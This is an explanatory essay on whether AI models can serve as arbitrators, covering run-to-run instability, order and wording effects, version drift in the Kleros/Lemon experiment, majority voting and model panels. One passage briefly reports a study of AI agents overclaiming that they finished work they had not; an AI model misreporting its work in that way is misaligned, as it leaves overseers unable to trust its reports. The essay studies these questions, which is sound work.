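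Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have modes meant to make a model give the same output for the same input. When Qin and colleagues tested them, most setups passed every comparison on a small Llama model, but every setup failed some comparisons of each kind on a small Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they backed it with computer-checked proofs.

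Speed used to be the main objection to making a model's runs identical. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's fix in September 2025 gave 1,000 identical runs but cut the server's output by about 61.5%, and the SGLang team later reduced the loss to about 34%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of batches in November 2026 while adding only 4–17% to the time per word.

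An arbitration institution that runs an openly published model on its own machines could now have nearly full determinism at a modest cost. An institution that rents a model depends on what the provider offers. *LLM-42* (January 2026) still described deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification.

If the system were deterministic, a losing party could ask an auditor to rerun the case and check that the award came from the promised configuration. Determinism would also stop anyone from rerunning the case until their preferred side won, if the institution had fixed the seed in advance.

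### The 500 split appeals

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (January 2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how much of this variation reaches legal conclusions. To get hard cases, they chose 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which the three judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models they were testing had almost certainly seen the original decisions during training.

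They then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words and at a temperature of zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner.

| Model | Questions on which it was unstable | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
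| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The instability figures count a question as unstable whether its 20 answers split 19 to one or ten to ten. On many questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave only a few stray answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 20 times on 57% of the questions and gave its more common answer at least half the time on the rest, so overall at least 78% of its answers matched its usual one for that question.

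But 20 runs can miss real variation. If an arbiter decides for the builder 95% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 runs will favour the builder and the case will look stable. A tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one decision against the builder.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The expert found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. All three models were unstable on one free-speech case, which depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary. They concluded that it did in some runs but not in others. "Workmanlike" in the bakery's contract is the same sort of standard.

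Most of the questions that drew inconsistent answers did so from only one of the three models. Just 24 drew them from all three, about twice as many as chance would produce. If the models were all inconsistent on the same questions, institutions could recognise those cases and send them to people.

The models agreed with the courts about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme thought a good model should do slightly better than that, though nowhere near 100%, since the judges themselves disagreed. The models agreed with each other much more often, on 70–79% of answers. They may have learned similar habits from similar training. It's also possible that o1's summaries favoured one side in some questions, which would have made all three models more likely to give the same answer and to disagree with a court that had read the full record.

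Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested o1 separately on 50 of the questions, because OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1.0. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%. It was probably more stable than GPT-4o despite the higher temperature, an early sign that models that reason at length might be steadier. All four models are now two years old, and the builder or the owner can't use their scores to predict how a current arbiter would behave.

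### Repeat runs on later models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a larger study of legal work, which tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and ran each task 1,000 times. On multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, the models gave matching answers 97–100% of the time. When they had to apply legal principles to new facts, their answers matched 62–92% of the time on simpler tasks and 17–61% on complex ones. Answers counted as matching only if both the conclusion and the reasoning agreed, so these figures make the models look less consistent than they would if only the winning side were compared. The drop from simple to complex tasks is more relevant to arbitration than any single percentage.

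The newest repeat-run studies, from autumn 2026, cover document labelling and answer grading but not disputes. Several test decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A decision model couldn't write an award with reasons, but its probabilities show how close each judgement was.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the bakery's problem because it used real contracts. The researchers asked models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. In one test, they sent the same request 12 times for each of 30 statements. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 12 matching answers on all 30 statements, Jev and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so on 29, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 24.

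Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeatedly sent 50 requests to five decision models, which had to pick the better of two answers. Each model repeated its own verdict on 96–100% of the requests.

When a language model contradicts itself, the disagreements can cluster around one kind of judgement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had been honest about unfinished work. The model graded each of 774 reports eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. Most of the splits were over whether an agent had claimed to finish or had only failed to mention that it hadn't.

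All this suggests that a current model would decide a clear case the same way almost every time. It is harder to say how consistent it would be on a disputed construction file. Labelling one statement takes one short judgement, whereas the bakery's award depends on four: what "workmanlike" requires, who has to prove the cause of the leak, which roofer is more convincing and how much to deduct. A model that repeated itself 97% of the time on each judgement would repeat all four only about 89% of the time, if the judgements varied independently.

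### Steady totals and unsteady cases

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models on Google's cloud service judge which of two chatbot answers was better, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Each model judged every pair ten times. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So fixing the version, as Hall proposes for prediction markets, isn't enough to make decisions consistent, and how much they vary depends heavily on the model.

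Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model in the study, flipped about 5% of its verdicts. On items where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was around 40%. Yet when Ayyagari used its verdicts to rank ten chatbots, the same ones ranked highest in all ten reruns, because the reversals largely cancelled out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) also found that totals stayed stable while individual verdicts changed.

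An arbiter's track record can look steady even when its decisions in individual cases change. If an institution reran 5,000 construction awards, builders might win 58% of them both times, but the winner could still change in several hundred cases. A steady average doesn't help the parties in those cases, because each gets only one decision.

A published award also shows only one run. If the builder's lawyer finds an earlier case about a roof that a second contractor had altered, the lawyer can't tell whether the builder in that case would have won 99 runs in 100 or 55. The institution could run the case 100 times and publish the number beside the award, at very little cost. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled a whole contract for about one cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If a run of the bakery file cost 50 times as much, 100 runs would cost about $57, compared with the $2,500 that the American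 Arbitration Association charges the builder.

### Order, wording and irrelevant material

The easiest test of consistency is to give the model the same case file more than once. In practice, similar disputes reach an arbiter in different words and with the documents in a different order, and neither difference should affect who wins.

Subramanian swapped the order of the two answers being compared. The strongest decision models changed 7.7–12.9% of their verdicts, and the weakest changed 38.6%. These models had almost always given the same verdict when the request was identical, so order mattered much more than chance. The effect probably depends on how close the two options are in quality. When Ayyagari swapped the order of two chatbots of clearly different quality, the overall winner stayed the same and verdicts flipped no more often than before.

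A model's judgement can also depend on the order in which it sees the evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The order had a robust effect on GPT-4o's judgements of guilt and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Instructions meant to prevent this didn't reliably work. The researchers adapted the test from research on people, and earlier studies have found that judges are also open to such effects.

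An order effect could easily bias arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's AI-led rules, the builder files first because the builder is claiming money. If an arbiter read submissions in the order they arrived and favoured the first account, it would favour claimants in every case. Rerunning the same file would not reveal this, because every run would have the same bias. A tester would have to put the owner's documents first and see whether the result changed.

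Irrelevant material can also change a judgement. In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked models about one statement, then asked again while also showing them 16 other statements about the same contract. The models didn't have to answer the others, and the correct answer stayed the same. Each of the ten models changed between 4 and 15 of its roughly 90 answers, though some of those would have changed if the question had simply been repeated. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to label all 17 statements, moving the important one from first to last changed 14 of its 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong.

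Wording effects are harder to measure, because a reworded question can differ slightly in meaning and a model's answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for the second problem by comparing each model's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same wording. Across 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task that asked for a rating on a scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

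*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five small open models on 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording the question, with the facts and legal authority unchanged, altered 13.8–23.3% of the verdicts. These models are much weaker than any an institution would choose today, and 30 cases is a small sample. Even so, parties would not accept an arbitrator whose decisions changed this often with the wording of the question.

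*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that a model can gain consistency in one respect, such as across repeated runs of the same file, while losing it in another, such as across different wordings. So a vendor that advertises identical results on identical files hasn't shown that the wording doesn't matter. However, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), scenarios on which a model varied between repeats were also more likely to get a different verdict when their details changed, though the correlations were modest (0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model). An institution could therefore use repeat runs to find some of the cases that are sensitive to such changes, but it would miss others.

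An arbiter is supposed to respond to arguments, but not to wording. *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how models respond to arguments.

### Voting over several runs

An obvious remedy is to run the case several times and go with the majority. Suppose each run of the bakery file has a 70% chance of favouring the builder, and the runs are independent. With five runs, the builder needs at least three. The chance of exactly three is 30.9%, of four 36.0% and of five 16.8%, or about 84% in total. Voting therefore raises the arbiter's repeatability on this file from 70% to 84%, and fifteen runs would raise it to 95%.

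Majority voting helps least when runs are almost evenly split, which is when the parties need it most. If a single run favours the builder 55% of the time, a vote of five runs does so only 59% of the time. If the builder ought to lose, voting makes the wrong result more likely. An arbiter that reaches the wrong result in 70% of single runs will reach it in 84% of five-run votes.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether voting improved accuracy on their contracts, using human annotators' labels as the correct answers. With three identical requests per vote, accuracy on the 30 statements changed by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models. Voting over varied requests raised accuracy on the same statements by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but lowered it for three of the four models on 93 other contracts. None of the changes was clearly different from zero. Voting corrected some wrong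 answers, but it also overruled some correct ones when most runs were wrong.

Voting could not correct many of the errors because the model made them every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of the 30 statements the same way in all 12 identical requests, and it was wrong on five of them. On the 93 other contracts, Jev was unanimous on 84 statements and Claude Sonnet 5 on 76, but only 80% of Jev's unanimous answers were right, compared with 92% of Sonnet's. An institution that chose between the two on repeatability alone would have picked the less accurate model.

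Determinism has the same limit. If a model has a 51% chance of deciding for the builder, fixing the seed makes it give the same answer every time but doesn't make the builder's case any stronger. The owner would see a repeatable decision and have no way to know that another seed, or the same facts in slightly different words, could have produced the opposite one.

Repeat runs are more useful for identifying close cases than for showing that a decision is right. An institution could run each file 20 times, putting the owner's documents first in half the runs. If the runs disagreed, the parties would learn that their case was close for this model, and the institution could send it to a human arbitrator. If all 20 agreed, the parties would know what the model was likely to decide, but they would still need another way to check whether the decision was right.

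## What changes when the model or its version changes

Repeat runs test only one configuration of an AI arbiter, and an institution may not keep that configuration for long. Suppose a builder and a bakery owner study an arbiter's past awards before they sign a contract. If the arbiter runs on a different model by the time the roof leaks and they have a dispute, those awards are evidence about a system that won't hear their case.

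### How long a model lasts

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) counts five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026. Providers also withdraw old versions. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail (*Model deprecations*). It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's full name. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its general models and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release. Some disputes, such as one over a new roof that leaks, can take longer than that to arise.

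A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, because some names are only labels that the provider can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

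Using a name tied to one exact version is safer, but the model's behaviour can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one measured tendency halved over seven weeks while the version name stayed the same, and the researchers found no notice from the provider. This seems unusual, since 97.5–98.8% of answers matched when they sent Claude models identical requests two to four weeks apart.

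The rest of the configuration changes too. An arbiter that can search the web will find different pages next month. Settings can also disappear. From Claude 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models reject any temperature other than the default, so an arbiter that moved to one of them could no longer follow a clause requiring a temperature of zero. Institutions also update their own software. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for release 1.6 of its AI Arbitrator include changes to AI-assisted review. A change like that may not affect who wins, but only a test on old cases would show whether it does.

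Anyone relying on an AI arbiter's track record is safest treating the system as a new arbiter when its version, instructions or sources change, until somebody has checked that it decides the old cases the same way.

### The Kleros experiment

The best test on real disputes used cases from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon sends some customer complaints to Kleros, where a randomly selected panel of crowdsourced jurors decides them. Members of the Kleros research team gave 99 of these cases to AI models, with the same decision rules that the jurors had used, according to Ast, George and Dean's Wolters Kluwer article.

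| Model | Customer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The jurors' own decisions were closer to those of Opus 4.7 than to ChatGPT's.

Opus 4.7 and its successor agreed on 88 of the 99 cases, but ten of the other eleven changed in Lemon's favour. Of the 14 customers who won under the older version, ten would have lost under the newer one.

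Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two versions differed only because of run-to-run variation, each changed case would be equally likely to move in either direction. The eleven changes would then have 2,048 (2^11) equally likely combinations of directions. In 24 of these, at least ten changes favour the same side (12 for Lemon and 12 for the customers), so the probability of a split this lopsided is about 1.2%. This calculation assumes that the eleven cases are independent. If several of them depended on the same term in Lemon's contract, the split would be less surprising.

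The models' written reasons suggest that the results differed because Opus 4.8 applied a stricter burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 to an online processor, made with a Lemon card that nobody had used since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Its reasoning was that the money had gone to a legitimate processor, which fitted a data breach at another company better than a failure by Lemon.

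Neither decision is absurd, and Opus 4.8 may well have been the more consistent of the two. The one decision that shifted in the customer's favour applied the same stricter rule. A new version can therefore be more consistent than its predecessor and still make the predecessor's record misleading. The bakery dispute is vulnerable to this sort of change because the contract doesn't settle who has to prove what caused the leak. If the old version made builders prove that their roofs were sound and the new one makes owners prove that they weren't, 200 earlier awards about altered roofs would mislead the owner.

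Ast, George and Dean run or supervise a company that sells decisions by human juries, so evidence that AI arbiters are inconsistent is in their interest. But they have published the data, and anyone can rerun the 99 cases.

### Do newer versions get stricter?

Guo found much larger shifts in a different kind of judgement, peer review. Twenty models rated papers submitted to ICLR, a big AI conference, on a scale from clear rejection to clear acceptance. In a sample of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 rated 82% on the accepting side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 12% that way. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. On 183 papers drawn at random, the share rated on the accepting side fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions.

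The two versions still largely agreed about which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers (1 would mean the same order). Most of the change came from a stricter standard, but the outcome of arbitration often depends on how strict the arbiter's standard is.

Better instructions didn't fix this. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. Across all the changes to the instructions and software, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 points, while the gap between versions never fell below 43. Opus 5.5 also listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, after the reviews were rewritten to keep only the technical points. For an institution that uses these models, keeping the same version therefore matters more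 than keeping the same instructions.

A newer model may judge more leniently than the one it replaces, so parties cannot allow for a version change by assuming that the new model is stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of openly published models on research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one, while the newer Gemma model may have been slightly stricter. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. The same model could tell good computer code from bad.

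Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change, and the distinction applies fairly well to arbitration. If a new arbiter requires more proof from every claimant, the parties can restore the old balance by changing their contract. If it ranks the cases differently by strength, no general adjustment will restore the old decisions, and somebody has to run it on the old cases to learn how it decides. If it can no longer distinguish strong cases from weak ones, the institution shouldn't use it, though fluent reasons in the awards could hide this problem for some time.

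### Advice on breaking a contract

Models from different developers can disagree even more than versions of one model do. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five models on an old question in contract law. Suppose a builder has agreed to work on a bakery, but a hotel then offers enough for the builder to abandon the bakery, compensate its owner in full and still come out ahead. Some legal theorists regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying, so they think the builder should take the hotel's offer. Others think the builder should keep the promise.

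Claude Opus 4.1 advised breaking the contract 3.9% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 100% of the time. In a summary of the study, Rizner adds that all five models correctly worked out when breaking the contract would pay, even though their advice differed. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24.4 percentage points for Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and made no difference to GPT-5. The same sentence in an arbiter's instructions could therefore shift two models' judgements in opposite directions.

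These models were giving advice, not deciding disputes. An arbiter would have to decide what the builder owed after leaving. All five models might agree on that, since the advice to leave assumed that the builder would pay. The 96-point range is therefore a poor guide to how often AI arbiters would disagree about awards. It does suggest that models treat promises differently, which could matter when a contract uses a term like "reasonable" or "good faith". Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI and published the paper. One of the two models at the extremes is no longer available, and the other will be withdrawn within days.

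### Choosing the model that favours you

Lemon would win 85 of the 99 cases with Opus 4.7 and 96 with ChatGPT 5.5. Over 10,000 similar complaints, that is a difference of about 1,100 wins. If one run costs 57 cents, as for the bakery file, a company could find this out by testing three models on 99 old cases for about $170, but the same test wouldn't make sense for a customer with a single $60 complaint.

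The Wolters Kluwer article points out that if a company knows a model tends to favour the company, it has a strong incentive to name that model in its contracts. A model named in a standard contract would decide every customer's case, whereas human arbitrators may change from one case to the next, and the other side usually has some say in choosing them.

This is less of a problem between two businesses with good lawyers. Both can test the candidate models, and negotiating over which one to use would be like negotiating over which state's law applies.

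### Naming a model in the contract

Rizner recommends that parties who expect AI to be involved consider agreeing on a "model of record" in advance. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) drafted such a clause in *Generative Gap Filling*. They want courts to use models as evidence of what the parties to an incomplete contract would have agreed to. They don't recommend letting models draft decisions, but an arbitration clause could use the same wording.

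Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause refers to "Model X, version Y or any successor". The phrase "or any successor" would let Opus 4.8 take over from Opus 4.7. They also think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover later versions, much as a contract that refers to an industry standard often covers later revisions of it. A party that wants the version frozen would have to say so. Under that rule, a clause that named only "Claude Opus" in February 2026 would have covered five different versions by the end of September.

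Freezing the version works well for short contracts. Google Cloud lists Opus 4.7 as retiring no sooner than 16 April 2027, so a prediction market that closes before then could safely name it, as Hall proposes. For longer contracts, the parties depend on the provider to keep the model available. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users and, by request, to developers. It describes this as a decision specific to that model.

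An institution could avoid the problem by running an openly published model on its own machines, where nobody can retire it. The parties would then be stuck with that model's mistakes. After five years they might have to send a serious dispute to an arbiter far worse than newer ones on the market. A sensible clause would name an exact version, say who picks the replacement, and set a test the replacement has to pass.

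### Testing a replacement on old cases

Supporters of AI arbiters have a strong reply to the objection about versions. A new model can decide old cases again to show the parties how their results would have changed, whereas a retired human arbitrator's successor can't rehear sixty old cases for that purpose. At 57 cents a run, deciding all 5,000 of an institution's construction cases again would cost $2,850. The institution could then publish the new decisions beside the old ones, and the new model would start with a record as long as its predecessor's.

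*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a new set. It measures drift as the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. For the two Opus versions at Lemon, that share is 11 in 99, or 11%. A changed decision may be better than the old one, but the institution can use the changes to choose which cases to read. The share doesn't show which way the decisions moved. Eleven changes split six to five in opposite directions would also give 11%, and no company would gain much from them.

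In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the newer model graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

Testing an arbiter's decisions would take more old cases, because a win or a loss carries less information than a score out of 1,000. At Lemon's rate of change, 20 old cases would produce about two changed decisions, and both could favour the company by chance. Even if every change favours the same side, there must be at least six for the probability of such a one-sided result by chance to fall below 5%. At that rate, an institution should expect to need about 54 cases to see six changes.

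Another weakness of old cases is that the new model may have read about them in training. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognising, when about five would be expected from its usual behaviour. If an institution publishes its awards, a later model could match them from memory, and the test would show less drift than there is. The institution should keep some decided cases unpublished, which shouldn't be hard in arbitration, where most awards are confidential.

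### Lists, disclosure and objections

The Kleros paper proposes that institutions borrow three more safeguards from human arbitration: lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version in every case, and a right to challenge a model whose known leaning gives reasonable grounds for suspicion.

An approved list would keep out models that fail basic tests, but a company could still choose the listed model most likely to favour it. Drawing a model at random after the dispute begins would prevent this, but it would give up the predictability that many supporters want from an AI arbiter.

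Disclosing the model version takes almost no effort, and every other safeguard depends on it. Nobody can link an award to a track record without knowing which version produced it. The version's name alone won't help a customer with a $60 complaint, but a consumer group could use it to run the same tests as the company and publish the results.

A right to challenge is harder to design, because the parties would need to agree on what counts as a leaning. Opus 4.8 decided for Lemon in 95% of the cases. That may be bias, or most of the complaints may have been weak. Comparing the model with human jurors or other models would show that it is unusual, but not that it is wrong. An easier rule would let a party object whenever a new version changes more than a set share of old decisions and most of the changes favour the other side. That party could then insist on a human arbitrator, or on the old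 version while it is still available.

### Panels of several models

The Kleros paper favors a panel as the remedy. Models are cheap, so it suggests that several, or even dozens, could vote on each dispute, like the large citizen juries of ancient Athens.

The mathematics behind this idea is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. It holds that if every voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7^3) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

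Real panels are much closer to the second case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the models were right 71% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 80% of the time, but it was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average member. On another dataset, the models were right 92% of the time on average and the majority 93.3%. Although the three models come from different companies, Hossain and colleagues calculate that together they carry about as much information as 1.4 independent models.

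Adding more models to a panel of judges helps very little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. By Kohli's formula, no number of similar models could provide more than about 2.6 independent votes.

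Those tests don't involve disputes, but Arbel and Hoffman found the same pattern with contracts. They hid one clause in each of 119 commercial agreements and asked six models to choose among four possible versions of it. The models were usually right, but their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.54, and all six missed the same five clauses. Each of those clauses seems to have reversed what such contracts normally provide, so a panel of models would give the least protection to a party that bargained for an unusual term.

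Averaging several models' awards doesn't remove a bias they share. If three models set awards to builders $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 too low, their average is $3,000 too low. Voting can make a shared bias worse, as it can with repeated runs of one model. Suppose all three models give a company's records too much weight, and each is right in 40% of some group of disputes. If their votes are independent, the majority will be right in only 35.2% of those disputes.

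The Lemon results suggest that a panel's decisions depend heavily on which models are on it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both decided for the customer in the same four cases, and ChatGPT did so in three cases, which could add at most three more customer wins. By majority vote, a panel of these three models would have decided for the customer in four to seven cases, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. A company that can't choose a single favourable model could get much the same result by choosing two of the panel's three members.

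A panel of three models is still useful when a provider replaces one of them. The new version can change the result only in cases where the other two disagree, so most of the panel's track record still applies after the update. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest treating a split among the models as a sign that the dispute needs ordinary human scrutiny. An institution could do much the same when repeat runs of a single model disagree.

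## How a past decision can be judged right or wrong

In the Kleros experiment that Wolters Kluwer published, Lemon won 85 of 99 disputes when Claude Opus 4.7 decided them and 96 when ChatGPT 5.5 did. These numbers don't show which model decided better. A list of winners is evidence of an arbiter's quality only if someone can judge whether the outcomes were right, and people who argue for trusting an AI arbiter on its record assume this is possible.

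Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes three ways to show that a machine decides more accurately than a human judge. On the consensus path, everyone concerned accepts that the machine is more accurate. On the comparison path, researchers measure the machine and the humans against the same standard. On the process path, people agree that the machine's method is more likely than a human judge to produce correct decisions. Hasday, a law professor, had courts in mind, but the builder's claim for $40,000 is a good test of all three paths.

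### Baseball's automated strike zone

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire decides whether the ball crossed the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. Hasday reports that human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Major League Baseball grades its umpires with a tracking system that locates the ball to within a fraction of an inch. Even people who want to keep human umpires concede that the system is more accurate.

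They concede this even though nobody has fully settled what the strike zone is. The written rule makes the zone three-dimensional, with its top halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers. Under that rule, a pitch that just clips the bottom of the zone's front is arguably a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. While testing the machine in the minor leagues, the league switched to a flat zone, which contradicts the rule but better fits those expectations. For the 2026 season, Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* gives a zone 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the player's height.

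A fan can think that 53.5% is the wrong number and still agree that the machine applies it correctly. The league has the authority to pick the number, and whether the machine applied it correctly can be measured. The builder and the bakery's owner had similar authority over their contract before they signed it. If they had required the roof not to leak during a two-hour hose test, an outsider could check whether an arbiter's decision on that point was right. They wrote "workmanlike" instead, presumably because no list of tests covers everything a builder can do badly.

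In 2026 the major leagues adopted the machine as a check on human umpires. Batters, pitchers and catchers can challenge calls until their team has had two challenges fail. Players made 10,557 challenges over the season, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so that 54% isn't the umpires' error rate, and it doesn't show how many errors went unchallenged. Hasday cites a count of 34,294 wrong calls in 2018, about 14 a game, whereas challenges corrected about 2.3 a game in 2026. If umpires have improved since 2018, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but players probably still let most mistakes stand. Success also depended on who challenged: catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. An arbitration institution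 that judged its arbiter by successful complaints would likewise miss errors nobody complained about, and its results would depend on who complained.

Hasday uses a formula to explain why courts have nothing like the robot umpire. Out of 100 cases, let A be the number that are clear, meaning that all judges who reviewed the evidence fully would agree, and let B be the number that aren't. Let C and D be the shares of clear cases that humans and the machine get wrong. A consensus can form that the machine is more accurate if

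A × (C − D) > B.

If 95 of 100 pitches are clear, and a human misjudges 8% of those while the machine misjudges none, the human makes an average of 7.6 more errors than the machine on clear pitches. The machine would therefore make fewer errors overall even if it got all five unclear pitches wrong and the human got them all right.

Construction disputes would fail this test. If 40 of every 100 disputes that reach an arbiter are clear and human arbitrators get 10% of those wrong, a machine that decided every clear case correctly would avoid four errors, far fewer than the 60 unclear cases in which the formula assumes it would do worse. Even if humans got all 40 clear cases wrong, the machine would still fail. Clear cases are less common in arbitration than in baseball because lawyers choose which cases to bring and seldom bring those with an obvious answer, whereas umpires must call every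 pitch. The formula is deliberately harsh, and Hasday admits that a machine wouldn't do worse in every unclear case. But supporters need evidence about those cases to justify a kinder assumption, and that evidence is missing.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

The comparison path requires agreement on what a decision is for, a way to measure whether it achieved that, and a machine that does better by that measure. Bail is the best-known example. A judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and the usual aim is to prevent flight and danger while jailing as few people as possible. Researchers can count how many released people miss a court date or get arrested again. In a 2018 study that Hasday cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4–24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by 18.5–41.9% without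 increasing crime.

These are estimates because nobody can observe how jailed people would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people, and the algorithm would also release 70, but 15 of its 70 are people the judge jailed. Nobody knows whether those 15 would have returned to court. They might have behaved differently from released people with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something the files leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

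Researchers can partly get around this if courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 people and a lenient one releases 85. The researchers take the lenient judge's 85, whose later conduct they know, and let the algorithm choose 15 of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If the algorithm's group misses fewer court dates, the algorithm chose better. But researchers can't use this comparison to evaluate decisions about the people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

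Critics dispute all three steps of the bail comparison. Some consider removing racial disparities an equally important aim. Others object to the measures, since a person can miss a court date because of a sick child, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. One study found that a widely used risk program was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

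The builder's claim does well at the first step, because lawyers broadly agree that a contract should be read as the parties intended when they made it. It fails at the second because, as Hasday says of contract law generally, no conceivable measure would show whether the judge had found that intention. If the arbiter awards the builder $40,000 and the owner pays, no later event corresponds to a missed court date. The closest equivalent would be a roofer stripping the roof next spring and finding where the water got in. That would settle what caused the leak, but not whether the work was "workmanlike" or who should have had to prove the cause.

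### Matching the decisions of appeal judges

Hasday therefore proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the subject of the dispute. Human and machine judges would decide cases at the same level, and researchers would count how often judges on a higher court agreed with each group. His example is the American immigration system, where a board of 23 judges decides appeals from a written record and a federal court must hear any further appeal within its jurisdiction. Machines could fill some of the board's seats. As a refinement, a new court just above the board would review a random sample of both human and machine decisions.

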